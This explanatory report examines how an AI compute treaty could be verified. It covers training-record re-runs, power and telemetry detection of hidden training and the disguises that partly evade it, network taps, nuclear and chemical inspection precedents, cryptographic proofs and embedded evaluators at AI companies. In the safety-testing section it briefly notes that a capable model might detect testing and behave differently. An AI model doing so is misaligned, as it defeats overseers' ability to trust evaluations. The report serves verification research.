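*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) introduced the idea of checking a training run through its own records. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory, which an inspector could retrieve later. Developers would keep enough information about every training run to prove how those weights were produced. A snapshot that matched none of the declared runs would point to a hidden one. States would also monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could collect a large stock of untracked chips.

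Training happens in steps, and each step starts from the weights that the previous one produced, so inspectors can check a run in pieces. Suppose the institute saves the weights 1,000 times during its run and gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy when it is saved, so that it can't alter the record afterwards. The inspectors pick one saved copy at random, load it on a machine they trust, feed in the data that the record lists next, and run the declared program to the point where the next copy was saved. If their result is close to that copy, that stretch of the record is probably genuine.

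Inspectors need to check only a few pieces of the run. If a fraction p of the record is false and they test k random pieces, they find at least one false piece with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 5% of the record false, 60 tests find a false piece 95% of the time. These tests would repeat 6% of the Korean run, or about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, and 16 H100s could keep pace with the institute's 256. The number of tests does not depend on the size of the run, so re-running takes a smaller share of the computation in larger projects.

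Checking a developer's records by re-running the computation has two difficulties. First, Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might fake records that pass the test for training that never happened, and the extra tests that would expose this are still a research problem. Second, even honest repetitions don't match exactly. Computers round every sum, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order changes with the chip, the software and the other work in progress. In one experiment, 1,000 repetitions of the same request to the same model, with no deliberate randomness, gave 80 different answers. Inspectors therefore have to decide how large a difference to accept.

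For inference, researchers have made substantial progress on the problem of honest variation. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) had the operator and the inspector use the same random seed, which fixes the random choices a model makes among possible next tokens (pieces of words). More than 98% of tokens then matched. When the operator secretly swapped in a compressed version of the model, the method distinguished the two almost perfectly within 300 tokens. An inspector can also check an answer faster than the operator produced it, because the chips can process a finished text all at once. In principle, operators could instead supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was correct and reveals nothing else. At the speeds cited in *DiFR*, proving a single 2,000-token answer would take weeks.

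### Whether the machine ran anything else

Even a genuine record may be incomplete. At half their theoretical speed, the institute's chips need about 280,000 chip-hours for the declared run, and the licence allows 307,200. The difference is enough for 5 × 10^22 FLOP, five times the largest run that MIRI's draft allows without permission. The inspectors therefore also have to account for idle time and the possibility that the chips run faster than the institute admits.

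This kind of accounting gets harder as sites grow. An inspection that left 1% of the Korean site's capacity unexplained would miss less than 10^22 FLOP in 50 days. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 1% is a thousand chips, which could complete a prohibited run of 10^24 FLOP in 23 days.

A chip's power use varies with the kind of work it does. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of other work. A program trained on these recordings could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. They then disguised the training work in four ways and made 680 more recordings. The program detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the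 time. It detected the fourth only 48–88% of the time, depending on the model, until an additional rule raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

The sensor in that experiment belonged to the inspector, but chips also have built-in counters for measures such as power, temperature and memory use, which can be read with no overhead. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine of these counters on nine types of Nvidia chip. They recognised training with 98.2% accuracy overall, but only 43–87% in the hardest disguised cases. The method relies on the counters being accurate, and an operator in full control of the machine might well be able to falsify them.

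Another approach is to train a detector on recordings of permitted work and have it flag everything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the supply current of one H200 GPU for 23.4 hours and trained the detector only on inference and idling. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among the inference, usually within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The method depends on an accurate reference recording. Inspectors would notice if they had left out a permitted activity, because the detector would raise constant alarms, but an operator who corrupted the recording could make the detector miss hidden training without any sign that something was wrong.

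One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate from, but if every chip at a 100,000-chip site had a sensor and behaved the same way, inspectors would get about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Measuring a whole building's power use may be more practical. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and pause about once a second to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect this rhythm using a method borrowed from sonar. In simulations, a meter taking two readings a second detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false alarm rate. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a whole day the meter still caught at least 87% of such runs. Nobody has yet tried the method on a real data centre.

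In small training experiments, that disguise required 93–267% more computation to reach the same result, which would be ruinous for a company. But Scher and Thiergart think verification should make violations more than a hundred times as costly or slow, because a state might spend billions on evading it. Two to four times the computation is far below that.

Power measurement works well at sites licensed only for inference, where any training is a violation. At the Korean site, however, the chips are supposed to be training models. The permitted work in Kimpson's study did not include training, so it remains open whether a sensor could detect an undeclared training run hidden behind a declared one.

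Inspectors can also test directly whether a chip has spare capacity. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes sending a chip large calculations and timing how long it takes to return the results. A chip busy with other work would return them late, and the operator would find it hard to pass the calculations to weaker or distant machines without causing a delay.

**Network taps.** A tap copies the data passing through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The inspectors would receive only fingerprints of the traffic, while the operator kept the data. The inspectors could then pick fingerprints at random and demand the matching data for checking in a sealed facility. By the formula above, 3,200 random checks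 would have a 96% chance of detecting misreporting if 0.1% of the records were misreported. Taps at the boundary can't stop a secret computation inside the building, but they make it difficult to get the results out unnoticed. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

Taps inside the building, between the chips, would show more but are harder to make. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists unanswered questions about how to split the optical signals without weakening them too much and how to manufacture enough taps. It suggests starting with a pilot at a site that does only inference.

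Inspectors could also make large-scale training impractical, without having to see any code, by limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Copies of a model in training have to share their corrections to the weights at every step. For DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, each copy would send and receive about 1.3 terabytes every ten seconds or so. A group of 72 chips answering questions with the same model needs only about 1.4 megabytes per second, since questions and answers are short texts. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest connecting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside.

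Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested this on two machines with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Training sent 2–3 gigabytes per second between the machines, while text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation came closest to the proposed limit of 1 megabyte per second, with peaks of 700 kilobytes per second. They also tested a published training method in which the machines exchange results much less often. It cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, which would still take more than a day to send at the permitted speed. In these tests, the limit would have slowed training without slowing inference, but loading a model onto the chips also exceeded it, so a real system would need an exception for loading. Better distributed training methods are the main threat to the idea.

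MIRI's low thresholds also make slow connections between groups of chips a weaker safeguard. A group of 128 H100s can train a model without any outside connection, and at half its peak speed it would pass 10^22 FLOP in under two days and 10^24 in about six months. Slow connections would be a good safeguard if runs of 10^25 FLOP were permitted, but MIRI's limits would require groups of closer to 16 chips, which is too few to run some of the largest models efficiently.

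### Checks built into the chips

The most direct evidence of a computation comes from the chip that performs it. A feature called secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved system software. This software could produce the proofs of training and enforce the expiring licences that some licensing proposals call for.

Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough to monitor their own work. Chip designers usually care more about speed than about security. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and its competitor AMD's versions of such security features. Hardware flaws often cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The chip's designer and manufacturer may also be in the country under inspection or in the inspectors' own country.

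A compromise is to put a small, secure processor next to each existing chip and enclose both in a box that destroys the chip if someone forces it open. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a simple version would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

### Six layers, and how ready they are

Baker and colleagues sort all these methods into six layers. Each layer, if fully developed, could check compliance independently of the others.

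| Layer | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Clearest view of the computation | Weak security; chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Can be added to existing chips | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Power and other physical sensors, with re-running | Can be added to existing chips | Limited precision; need a computer that both sides trust |
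| Whistleblower programmes | Almost ready to use | Depend on how many people know, and their loyalty |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with many precedents | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Works without the host's consent | Other states can't check the findings |

The last three layers rely on people, and states could use them soonest. Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to the first Gemini models. Staff could also expose attempts to defeat the technical layers, since someone has to tamper with the sensor or swap the chip. But the Korean institute might need only a dozen people, and as AI systems take over more of the research, even the largest projects will have fewer insiders to report a violation.

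Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that, until there was much more research, a determined state could probably get around the technical layers. The experiments of 2026 are progress, but the chip-level ones used one or a few machines, and the study of a whole data centre was a simulation. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that two groups, Ulyssean and Amodo, have built prototype network taps, and that Amodo has also built a device to limit connection speeds.

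*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, tries to combine the pieces into a system that states could add to existing data centres within weeks or months. Taps would record everything, the operator would store the recordings, and a sealed facility would re-run random samples. Guards and sensors would continuously monitor the people inside, the cabling, the perimeter and any suspicious radio signals, while inspectors would examine the other equipment from time to time. Cankaya's target is for the additions to cost less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally 1%. For the Korean site, that would be less than $770,000, and ideally $77,000. Nobody has built the complete system.

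Cankaya writes in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that verification research is short of people and money, and that practically nobody in mainland China is working on verification for a treaty. That is a serious gap, because Chinese officials would also have to trust the equipment. The methods would also need constant revision. AMC Insights (2026), a blog at Uppsala University, notes that chemical weapons inspectors still largely follow procedures from 1997, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

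Scher and Thiergart would rely on inspectors' access to the site until the technical methods mature. Inspectors who live at the site, count the chips and sit in the control room need fewer sophisticated sensors. This is one of the better arguments for a few supervised projects at known sites, since no inspectorate could keep that kind of presence at thousands of data centres.

### From an alarm to a verdict

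If all goes well, the inspectors can report after 50 days that the chips were there throughout, that the samples matched the record, and that too little unexplained capacity remains for a forbidden run. More often, something will not match, which may mean cheating but may also mean a faulty memory chip or a bug in the inspectors' own software. The agreement will soon collapse if the inspectors treat every mismatch as a violation, but accepting every excuse would let a violator pass off cheating as a malfunction.

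Cankaya would have both sides agree beforehand on a procedure that ends in a finding of either error or intent. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could first ask for an explanation, then investigate the particular machines, then demand more intrusive checks and, if doubts remained, ask for the cluster to pause. The Korean run lasts only 45 days, so every step would need a deadline to settle the dispute before the model is finished.

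Cankaya argues that the system does not have to be perfect. A party that wants to stay in the agreement while secretly breaking it has to avoid detection every time, so it is deterred once the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the expected gain. This argument works for ordinary advantages but is less reassuring if a government believes that superintelligence would give it lasting dominance, because then hardly any penalty would be large enough.

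### Whether the model is safe

Even if every check succeeds and the inspectors are certain that the institute trained exactly the model it declared, that model may still be able to design a toxin. Baker and colleagues separate verifying a declaration from assessing what the declared model can do, because a party can make a completely honest declaration and still violate a rule, hoping that nobody notices the model's capabilities.

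A model's safety is much harder to establish than its origin. Inspectors can confirm the record of a model's origin by repeating steps the developer has described and checking for a known result, but to confirm safety they would have to know how the model will behave in situations nobody has tried. A test can prove that a model has an ability, but a failed test doesn't prove that the ability is absent. The testers may have prompted the model poorly, or it may manage the task later with better tools or a little extra training. A capable general model might even detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

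Inspectors also have no agreed standard to test against. Scher and Thiergart expect basic tools for confirming that inspectors are testing the right model, without exposing either side's secrets, to be available soon. But they warn that existing chips may not be secure enough to protect those tools against the most capable states. Even after the security problems are solved, many important properties may remain impossible to verify by testing, so they, like the treaty drafters, fall back on limiting the size of training runs.

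Tests during a run can still be useful. Under the licence sketched earlier, the institute pauses the run on days 15 and 30. The inspectors first compare the checkpoint's fingerprint with the training record, because a test of the wrong weights would be worthless. They can then check whether the model's errors are falling about as fast as the institute predicted, whether it has become good at tasks related to toxins, and whether it is still as narrow as the application promised. An unexpected jump would be a good reason to stop and investigate. These tests are less useful for predicting how the model will change later in the run, and a third of the computation takes place after day 30, so the finished model needs testing again.

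States can make inspection easier by writing rules about things inspectors can observe. Cankaya's examples include registering every checkpoint, running a standard set of tests on a model before anyone uses it, and avoiding designs whose reasoning people can't read. Inspectors could verify all of these with the methods above. Whether a compliant model is safe would still depend on how good the rules are.

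### Why the use of existing models is harder to check

The inspectors' task changes once the institute finishes the protein model and starts using it. Training a large model is one long computation that occupies many chips for weeks. Using the model, known as inference, consists of millions of short computations, and a harmful one may differ from a harmless one only in the text of the request. The chips perform nearly the same arithmetic for both, much as the Israeli computer could calculate the air flow around an aircraft or a missile. Power sensors and slow connections don't help here, so a person or a program has to read the requests and judge their purpose.

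Random sampling is also much less effective at catching forbidden use of an approved model. It works for training because a forbidden run has to take up a noticeable share of the machine. If one request in a million is part of a weapons project, the 3,200 checks that would reliably expose 0.1% misreporting have a 0.3% chance of including such a request. For a 95% chance of finding one, inspectors would have to read about three million requests. Cankaya regards this kind of violation as the hardest to detect and therefore designs the whole system around it.

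A model can also be used on a small scale away from the supervised site. To prevent this, Scher and Thiergart propose guarding the weights so well that they never leave the data centre, and monitoring everything that happens inside it. The Korean institute could accept these measures as a condition of its licence, but they would not affect the many large models whose weights are already on the internet.

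## How inspection and secrecy can be reconciled

To check the Korean institute's protein model, inspectors would handle its weights, training data and program, and any inspector could try to take a copy home. The institute might accept that risk in return for a licence. A company whose model cost billions would be less willing, and a government that used the model for defence would probably refuse. Inspectors of uranium plants, chemical factories and nuclear warheads have dealt with the same problem for decades and found partial solutions.

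### What each side wants to hide

The host's most valuable secret is usually the weights. The protein model's 70 billion weights would take up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Training methods take up far less space, and a person can memorise a useful trick. A data centre also holds its customers' questions and documents, which privacy law may forbid the operator to show anyone. Armies and intelligence agencies may even want to hide that they use a site. A rival could also use a full account of the chips and their workload to work out how far ahead the host is.

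Inspectors also need to keep some information secret. They can publish their general methods, but not which records they will check or when they will arrive, because the operator would keep those records clean. They would also hide the weak points of their equipment. In Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment with power sensors, one disguise was much harder to detect than the others, and a violator who knew which one could use it. If a whistleblower or an intelligence agency had tipped off the inspectors, they would have to protect that source too.

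Some of the host's secrecy protects people outside the site. If a supervised project trains a model that nobody else may train, a thief who copies the weights can run it with no inspector present, and can often remove its safeguards with a little further training. A stolen training method does slower but wider damage. With a method ten times as efficient, the owner of sixteen unmonitored H100s could match a run of 10^24 FLOP in about five months instead of four years.

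A company can cite safety to hide information that is merely profitable or embarrassing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) openly gives both safety and commercial reasons for not publishing everything about the company's safety work. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The AI Futures Project would have companies disclose everything except their model weights. That would make cheating harder but also reveal each new training method to people outside the agreement. In a regime that bans most large training runs and exempts a few, the methods probably need almost as much protection as the weights.

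Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could leak secrets and concentrate information and power. An inspectorate that held the secrets of every leading laboratory would be an attractive target for spies, so it should learn only what it needs to do its job.

### How inspectors got into the centrifuge halls

Natural uranium contains 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235. Most power reactors need 3–5%, and a bomb needs about 90%. In a centrifuge plant, thousands of fast-spinning cylinders, linked into groups called cascades, raise the percentage a little at a time. The same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how the operator connects and runs them. Inspectors therefore have good reason to enter the plant, but the owner may keep them out to protect the centrifuge design, because a country that learned it could build its own plant in secret.

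The standard inspection agreement of the early 1970s let a state ask for a special area around a commercially sensitive process. Inspectors would stay outside and measure all the uranium entering and leaving. This would reveal missing uranium, but inspectors could overlook a cascade rearranged to make bomb material from an undeclared supply. According to Walker's *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (2017), disputes over access to sensitive areas delayed a model approach for more than ten years.

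The project that settled the matter ran from 1980 to 1983. It brought together the countries that had centrifuge technology (Australia, Japan, the United States, and Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany, which had pooled theirs) and two inspectorates, the International Atomic Energy Agency and its European counterpart, Euratom. An American team compared several degrees of access for a plant planned at Portsmouth, Ohio. The compromise they reached is called limited-frequency unannounced access, and it works as follows:

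1. On routine visits, inspectors stay outside the centrifuge halls. They weigh the uranium cylinders, take samples and check that the operator's accounts balance.
2. Several times a year, at moments the operator cannot predict, they ask to enter a hall. The operator has up to two hours to cover sensitive equipment.
3. Escorts lead the inspectors along an agreed route. They look for pipes and valves that a fuel plant would not need, measure radiation through the pipe walls, check seals and take samples.

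In two hours, an operator can hang covers but can't rebuild a cascade and remove the traces. Inspectors see the casings and pipework, but not the rotors and bearings that someone would need to understand to copy the centrifuges. For plants of the size common at the time, the project recommended 4 to 12 surprise visits a year. Putting the idea into practice took longer. In PNNL's *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, a participant recalls that talks with the European countries and the United States were still going on in 1985.

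The approach was better at catching bomb-grade uranium than at catching extra reactor-grade uranium made from an undeclared supply. In the 1990s inspectors also began wiping surfaces with a cloth and analysing the dust, because even a single particle of uranium shows how far it has been enriched.

Surprise visits would work much less well for computers than for centrifuges. If an operator misuses a centrifuge cascade for a month, there is a 64% chance that at least one of twelve randomly timed visits that year will fall within that month. A data centre with 100,000 H100s can finish a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP in under six hours, so the chance that any of the twelve visits would coincide with it is less than 1%. The operator could also stop the program while the inspectors waited at the door, and the computation would leave no physical residue for them to sample. A computing regime would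 therefore need instruments that record continuously, so that the host can cover its secrets before a visit without destroying the evidence.

### How URENCO shares plants and guards the technology

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to pool their centrifuge work in the 1970 Treaty of Almelo. The resulting company, URENCO, belongs in equal parts to the British state, the Dutch state and two German utilities. The three countries share the technology under common secrecy rules, which a committee of their governments supervises. Other countries can buy enrichment without learning how the centrifuges work. An electricity company supplies natural uranium, pays for the enrichment and receives reactor-grade uranium.

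URENCO also has a way to put centrifuges in a country that is not allowed to learn their design. Its plant in New Mexico and a French company's plant at Tricastin both use centrifuges from Enrichment Technology Company, which URENCO and the French company jointly own. The supplier delivers them as a "black box", meaning that its own staff assemble the centrifuges and the operator runs them without learning how to make them.

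The worst leak of centrifuge technology came from an insider. In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist at a Dutch subcontractor, copied centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme. His network later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Khan had access through his job, and no international inspector was involved. An AI project that kept out foreign inspectors for fear of leaks could still have its secrets leaked by its own employees and suppliers.

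An AI company that sells answers while keeping the weights in its own data centre already works much like URENCO. A country could similarly host a supervised machine and use the model without being able to read its weights. This protection is weaker than URENCO's because a customer who collects enough answers from a model can train another model to imitate it, while a buyer of enriched uranium can't learn from it how to build a centrifuge.

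### Managed access at chemical sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a stronger right of inspection than the centrifuge owners accepted. Any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, including military bases. The host cannot refuse, although three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council can stop an inspection they consider frivolous or abusive. The host must let the inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

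Once inside, the inspectors work under managed access, which means the host may shield secrets but must still answer their question. The host can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to substances relevant to the convention. It can ask the inspectors to choose a number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them and, in exceptional cases, admit only some inspectors to a sensitive room. A host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way.

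The OPCW's chemical analysers can be set to compare a sample with the organisation's own library of relevant chemicals and display only the matches. A factory can therefore show that it is not making nerve agents while keeping the recipe of a new drug secret.

Britain practised challenge inspections at its own military sites before the convention existed and concluded that managed access could protect their secrets. But no member demanded a real challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so there is no evidence of how managed access would work at a base whose owner had something to hide.

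A data centre could borrow many of these measures. Staff could turn off screens and cover labels, and inspectors could count the chips in 20 rooms of their choice out of 200. These measures are less useful for finding out what the chips compute. Inspectors can sample the contents of a chemical reactor while a cover hides its construction, but in a data centre the computation they need to check is often the one the operator wants to keep secret. The time limits would also be far too long, because in 108 hours, 100,000 H100s could complete 19 forbidden runs of 10^24 FLOP each.

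### Information barriers

An inspector can check whether a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead by measuring its radiation, but a full measurement could also reveal details of the warhead's design. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement, compares it with agreed criteria inside a closed box, and shows only a green or red light.

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002. The devices' criteria included whether plutonium was present, whether it was weapons-grade, and whether its mass exceeded an agreed amount. Engineers built working demonstrations, but the governments never put the system into use. Britain and Norway later developed a simpler barrier together. Their work was an interesting test because Norway has no nuclear weapons and must not learn how to make them.

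The hard part is building a box that both sides trust. The host worries that it contains a hidden memory or transmitter, and the inspectors worry that a secret switch can turn the light green. Random selection helps with the second problem. Suppose the host supplies ten identical boxes, and the inspectors choose one for the measurement and take the other nine home to dismantle. If the host has rigged one box, the inspectors have a 1 in 10 chance of using it and will otherwise find it among the nine. If the host has rigged two, they are certain to find at least one. The box that measured the warhead never leaves the site, which also protects the host. Researchers at Princeton built such a box using the processor of the Apple II, a 1970s home computer, because nobody could have tampered with such an old chip to prepare for a warhead inspection.

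Even yes-or-no answers leak information. Inspectors who could keep asking whether a model had more than a certain number of weights would soon know its approximate size, because ten answers can narrow a number down to one of 1,024 equal ranges. The two sides would have to agree on the questions and how often inspectors could ask them.

### Computing versions of the closed box

Baker and colleagues and Scher and Thiergart describe several ways to check a computation without showing it to the inspectors.

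| Method | What inspectors learn | What stays hidden | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | Which approved program ran on which model, and the result | Weights and data | On sale, but probably not secure against the most capable states |
| Cryptographic proof | That a particular model produced a particular answer | Weights | Prototype for inference, far too slow for whole training runs |
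| Sealed room | Whether repeated samples match the record | Weights, data and program | Proposal |
| Jointly vetted taps and sensors | Fingerprints of data, or measurements such as power use | The data themselves | Prototypes and small experiments |
| AI inspector | An agreed conclusion | Everything else the AI has read | Speculative |

A secure enclave is a protected part of a chip that can process data while keeping them secret from the machine's owner. To test a model, both sides first approve a test program. The developer then loads the encrypted weights, the chip signs a statement identifying the program and weights it is using, and the enclave releases only the test score. Existing chips have weak security. The method also poses a political problem because the signature depends on a key installed by the chip's manufacturer, so Chinese inspectors would have to trust Nvidia, or American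 inspectors would have to trust a Chinese chip maker.

Cryptographic proofs avoid the need to trust the chip, and they have recently become much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a prototype called FlashProve and suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. The provider first publishes a short commitment that ties it to one set of model weights. It can then prove that those weights produced a certain answer without revealing the weights.

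In tests on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights, FlashProve could prove about 110 tokens per second on one H100, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer takes about 18 seconds, compared with weeks at the speeds cited in *DiFR* a year earlier. Proving an answer still takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as producing it.

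Inspectors could reduce the computation needed by asking for proofs of only a random sample of answers. If 0.1% of answers were misreported, checking 3,200 would probably expose it. Generating those proofs would occupy one H100 for about eight hours if each answer had 1,024 tokens, and an ordinary 24-thread computer would take about 15 hours to verify them one after another. Proving a training run would take much longer. If the proof had an overhead of 72 times, the Korean institute's chips would need almost nine years to prove their 45-day run.

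A FlashProve proof also doesn't show that the answer was harmless, or that other chips in the building were not training a forbidden model. Pogorelec adds that the team cannot promise that its paper, its machine-checked protocol and its running code match exactly. The program that produces the proofs has not been formally verified, and an error in it would be more likely to leak the host's secrets than to fool the inspectors.

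For training, a more practical option is a small data centre that neither side can enter alone. The host would bring in its encrypted records, the centre's machines would repeat randomly chosen parts of the training run, and only the verdicts would leave. Scher and Thiergart call this a mutually trusted data centre. They consider it "a tall order" and want work on it to begin early.

The room's security depends on how much information can leave it. The protein model's weights amount to about 1.1 × 10^12 bits. If the room could send out only 1,000 bits a day, smuggling the weights out disguised as verdicts would take about three million years. A page of text describing a new training method is only about 24,000 bits, which could be smuggled out in 24 days. Sealed rooms can thus protect weights extremely well, but they protect methods only if the verdicts are very short and nobody who has read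 the program remembers it after leaving.

Both sides would have to trust the machines in the sealed room and the taps and sensors around the main computer, just as they would the warhead detector. They could again build many copies, choose some at random to use and take the rest apart. But a modern chip has billions of components, and Baker and colleagues list checking a finished chip against its published design as an unsolved research problem. Simple, slow devices would be easier to trust, which favours power meters over devices that must repeat a training run.

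**AI inspectors.** Scher and Thiergart also suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could examine a model and report only an agreed conclusion. It could answer questions too complicated for a red or green light, such as whether a project's research is leading towards superintelligence. The two sides would first have to agree that the AI inspector was honest and that neither of them had trained it to favour one party, which is close to the problem that made them want a treaty.

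### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 two American companies began to give outside evaluators access to some of their most secret work. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the six evaluators have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports. It can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

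The first results show how much even a cooperative host may hold back. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which sounds broader than the categories announced three weeks earlier. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk freely but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing.

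Evaluators had less access and worked under stricter terms in a slightly older review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company had the right to block publication altogether, though it made no redactions. Evaluators who see more secrets have more to leave out, so a heavily redacted report can come from a better inspection.

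OpenAI followed on 16 November with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for a secure on-site environment, discussions with employees, publication and responsible disclosure. The company can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

The individual agreements are more limited than Anthropic's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project and says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff and decides on their requests for further access. The staff may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will disclose which requests OpenAI refused, and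 it accepts no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace.

Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential to the agreement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

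Some safety researchers were disappointed because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that only two of the four groups seem allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots, since nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but agrees that they fall short of the promise.

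In these arrangements, the evaluators act much like an information barrier. They see the evidence, and the public gets a conclusion and a description of what was withheld. This works only if readers trust the evaluators. A foreign government would have little reason to rely on a report with most of the key evidence removed, so an international body would need its own inspectors, from both sides, among those who see the full version.

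Inspecting a company is also much easier than inspecting a rival state. The company invites the evaluators, can approve them individually and can take them to court if they break a confidentiality agreement. The evaluators usually live under the same government as the company and are not trying to build a competing model. By letting them in, the company may gain public trust or meet a legal requirement. A government would have to admit people who might work for a foreign intelligence service. In 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq as cover to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications.

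METR and the other evaluators also have a different task from inspectors. They assess models that the companies have chosen to show them. They do not count chips or look for hidden training runs, and they can generally assume that the company is not running a large deception. The pilots are therefore useful practice for testing models, handling redactions and settling disputes, but they provide little evidence that inspections would work against a host determined to cheat.

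### Lighter checks at military sites

Secrecy and inspection conflict most over military computers. The earlier version of MIRI's draft treaty lets the supervising body use different verification methods at different sites. This is partly because a data centre that used to train frontier models needs closer monitoring than one that never did, and partly because armies and intelligence agencies may refuse to join a regime that puts foreign inspectors inside the clusters above the 16-chip limit that they own for purposes unrelated to AI. The supervising body would still have to confirm that nobody was doing dangerous AI work there, using methods worked out with the owner.

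MIRI's drafters concede that countries might reject the treaty if they saw this as unfair, especially if the body made decisions in an unbalanced way. The worry is reasonable because the United States and China have large military computing programmes and, under MIRI's later draft, would also control the technical body. They could agree to inspect each other's bases leniently while a university in a smaller country received the full inspection. The nuclear inspection system has a similar gap, because a state without nuclear weapons may withdraw uranium from inspection to fuel military submarines.

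Safety is a more serious objection, since a violator would choose the site with the weakest checks. El Capitan, the supercomputer that the United States uses to simulate nuclear weapons, has about 44,000 chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 at 16-bit arithmetic. At half their theoretical speed, they would perform 10^24 FLOP in about 13 hours. The same objection applied to Israel's secret site, which American officials could not enter, though the machine there was far slower.

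Exempting only small military clusters would not help much either. For an unmonitored cluster to need at least a year to reach 10^24 FLOP, it could have no more than about 63 H100s running at half speed, which is too few to satisfy a large army. A regime that banned only training runs above 10^26 FLOP could exempt clusters of up to about 6,300 H100s, but only by allowing much larger training runs everywhere.

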